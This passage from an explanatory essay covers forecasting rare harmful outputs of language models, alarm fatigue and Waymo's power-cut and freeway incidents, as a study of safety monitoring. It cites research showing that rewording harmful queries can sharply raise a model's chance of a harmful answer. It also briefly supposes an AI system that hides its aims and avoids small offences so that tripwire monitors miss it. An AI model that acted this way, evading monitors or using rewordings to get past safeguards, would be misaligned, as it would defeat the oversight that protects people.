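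Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest *p* grows as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and assume that, for the highest scores,

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

where one query in *n* has a score of at least ψ. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*. In practice this means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, developers measure the first two rows and forecast the other two:

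| Number of queries | −log *p* for the riskiest query | *p* for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who has seen no failures in 1,000 queries can therefore still get a warning. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried in the main misuse experiment. About a third of the forecasts in that experiment were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. They tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the evaluation, still far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

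These results can support claims about how often a known behaviour will occur if many more people ask the same kinds of question. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if the questions change, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries and that users may use models in new ways.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to 309 harmful queries and to 25 ordinary rewordings of each. Rewording a query could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording.

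They also accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, but the test was easy. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so almost every query they checked was closely related to some used for the forecast. Keeping all the rewordings of a query on the same side of the split would have been a harder test, and using queries on entirely new subjects would have been harder still.

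Taleb's objection to estimating tails applies here too, especially since the line is based on only ten points. If Sornette is right that a separate mechanism produces many of the largest events, ordinary near misses may contain no trace of it. Developers must also name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method can give rough probabilities for some grey swans but not for behaviours that nobody has thought to look for.

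## Whether an alarm leads to a safer outcome

A correct alarm reduces harm only if four more things go right. The alarm has to come early enough, someone has to sort dangerous novelties from harmless ones, enough people have to be free to respond, and the fallback has to be safe. If each of these works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only about 66% of the time, so about a third of disasters would still happen even with a perfect detector.

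Driverless cars are a useful test of these steps because their operators have to tell regulators what went wrong. The events below were not black swans, but if the steps fail for power cuts and roadworks, they are unlikely to work better for events nobody has imagined.

### Alarms that come too late

Woodside and Hendrycks include an objection about lead time in their list of criticisms: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." They reply that a detector could look for earlier and smaller signs, such as rogue systems already causing harm on a small scale, or act as a tripwire around a system that its developers don't yet consider safe. The tripwire would raise the alarm while people can still switch the system off. This is a good answer for dangers that grow in stages, but a weaker one for an AI system that hides its aims, because such a system has a reason to avoid small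 offences that would give it away.

The lead time needed depends on how long the people who receive the alarm take to check it, decide what to do and do it. Ten minutes may be plenty for stopping a fleet of cars but far too little for evacuating a city.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, observed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which patient monitors raised 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had raised in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

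The study could not fully separate fatigue from workload. A nurse with many alarms may respond late because they are busy elsewhere, though the delay is the same for the patient. Pausing the alerts, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis model, removes the true ones along with the false ones.

Novelty detectors are likely to make alarm fatigue worse, because almost all their alarms are false when the event sought is very rare. One remedy is a fallback that starts automatically, so that safety doesn't depend on a tired person. For example, a driverless car stops and signals for help when its software's uncertainty is high.

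### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars mostly recognized the dark signals. Waymo programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

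| Time | What happened, according to Waymo's filing |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals go dark, but the cars have no notable trouble for the first hours |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, answers slow down and some cars stay at intersections |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |

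The fleet had 829 cars in the affected area, which together made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted stops as cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

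City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the company's line for first responders 31 times and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

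Waymo dates the start of the trouble to about 5 p.m., but the head of the city's emergency department testified that problems with the cars started almost immediately. If she is right, Waymo had hours of warning. Even by Waymo's account, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo told the supervisors that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

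Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. His view fits the evidence, since the cars detected the dark signals but the company couldn't answer their requests quickly enough.

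The fallback was also poor, because stopping is safe for a single car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping in traffic can block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith argues for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the state a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. He adds that the cars could have received no remote help if the power cut had also taken down the wireless networks.

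### Why simultaneous requests are different

Suppose (with invented numbers) that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars normally send 10. If each car runs into trouble independently, more than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the staff soon catch up.

A power cut causes the same problem for many cars at once. If requests rise to 100 a minute and the staff can answer 20, the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 40 minutes. Even if requests then drop to 10 a minute, clearing the backlog will take another 80 minutes. Doubling the staff would not solve the problem, because the backlog would still grow by 60 a minute during the surge.

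A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will look well prepared until the first shock that causes many problems at once. The mortgage insurers of 2007 made a similar mistake.

Sending fewer requests helps more than a moderate increase in staff. If the cars in the example sent requests a tenth as often, the load would return to 10 a minute. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which acts as a stream monitor for the whole fleet.

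However, it covers only one known cause. Koopman worried about an earthquake, which might instead produce a surge of requests about rubble or blocked roads. An alert on the total number of requests would cover more surprises but would presumably also raise more false alarms. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

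### Construction zones on freeways

The freeway incidents of 2026 look more like detection failures, at least in part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

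Waymo gives two possible causes for the May entries. The cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone or wrongly prioritized avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second would be an error in decision-making, which a better novelty detector would not have prevented.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. In June it updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

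The problem came back on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" that had continued despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too.

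Waymo also recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. It has no final fix yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. People who would rather limit exposure than rely on detection favor this approach, which works whether or not a car can recognize a traffic cone.

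A second recall on the same day concerned traffic that police direct by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software on November 6.

### What failed in each incident

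In two other recalls, cars detected a hazard and then did the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations regulators are now examining happened after the update.

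The last column of this table is an interpretation of the reports.

| Incident | Did the cars detect the hazard? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yes, at least at first | Judgement about when to move again |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Yes, in most cases | Capacity to respond, and the fallback |
| Phoenix roadworks, April 2026 | No | Detection |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Response |
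| Bay Area roadworks, May 2026 | Unclear | Detection, judgement or both |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Yes, until something obstructed the officer | Probably detection, or memory of the officer's signals |
| Route 101 closure, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Police holding back traffic, November 2026 | Unclear | Detection or judgement |

Detection clearly failed in only one of the eight incidents in the table, which suggests that better detectors alone would have prevented only some of them. But engineers already knew about all these kinds of hazards, and the cars would probably fail to detect new kinds more often.

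### The cars' overall safety record

A system can fail in these ways and still have a very good average record. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has relied on such figures in earlier disputes.

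A crash rate leaves out some of the harm, though. It doesn't include the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late or a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone. The record also provides little evidence about shocks that hit the whole fleet at once, like the cyberattack discussed earlier. Waymo opened freeways to riders around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads.

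The cars' safety record does matter when choosing a fallback. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, suspending the service puts some riders at greater risk, because they will travel with human drivers instead. A detector that often stopped the fleet needlessly could therefore cause more injuries than it prevented.

### Near misses and continual redesign

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) proposes treating safety as a control problem. Engineers first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. The organisations that run and regulate the system then have to notice disturbances and correct for them. A disturbance could be a new kind of object on the road, a budget cut or a loss of staff.

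Dietterich wants operators to count anomalies, near misses and departures from the design domain, because these can reveal a new way of failing before anyone gets hurt. This is fairly simple for known hazards. Engineers set a safety margin around each one, and sensors record whenever the system enters that margin, for example by braking hard or coming too close to another object.

Some near misses don't show up in a system's measurements. Suppose a car must keep two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear. The car measures more than two metres and records nothing unusual, although it would have broken the rule if she had stayed where she was. To detect this, a program needs a causal model that can estimate what would have happened without her jump. Dietterich calls these cases counterfactual near misses and says that nobody has studied them.

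He also argues that engineers should never treat a design as finished. They tend to optimize a system against the hazards they know, which can leave it vulnerable to others. He would keep the whole design process ready to resume, including its simulations and records of earlier choices, so that a team can quickly revisit a choice and make a different one. An AI system might safely make some repairs itself, such as adding a new danger zone to a car's route planner, but others would require people to redesign the system.

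This is a more realistic aim than detecting every black swan in advance. Dietterich says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. It still depends on near misses that resemble the eventual disaster. In his summary, Dietterich also calls AI methods for anomaly detection "mature". That is hard to reconcile with his own example of a network that places many pictures of new classes among the familiar ones.

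Waymo's freeway incidents are a partial test of counting near misses. The company noticed its near misses in April and May, restricted the cars, looked for causes and updated the software in June, much as Dietterich recommends. By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Either the update didn't fix the original fault or the new entries had a different cause, so counting near misses was not enough to prevent them. But the count did show that the update hadn't stopped cars from entering closed lanes, apparently before anyone was injured.

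### What the rules require

Some rules require a system to detect when it can no longer operate safely. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars that still have a driver, requires the system to recognize all situations in which it needs to hand back control. Manufacturers must declare these types of situation, so the requirement is easiest to enforce for situations that have been listed. It also depends on having a driver who can take over, which a fully driverless car lacks.

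California's recent rules for driverless cars put more weight on the response. Sierra Daily News reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait during the power cut was about a hundred times that limit. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. Because officials detect the emergency, this rule can help even when the cars don't recognize the event.

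Potter reports that before freeways reopen to Waymo, the DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can test its cars on construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough for "other hazards". It has given no date for a decision.
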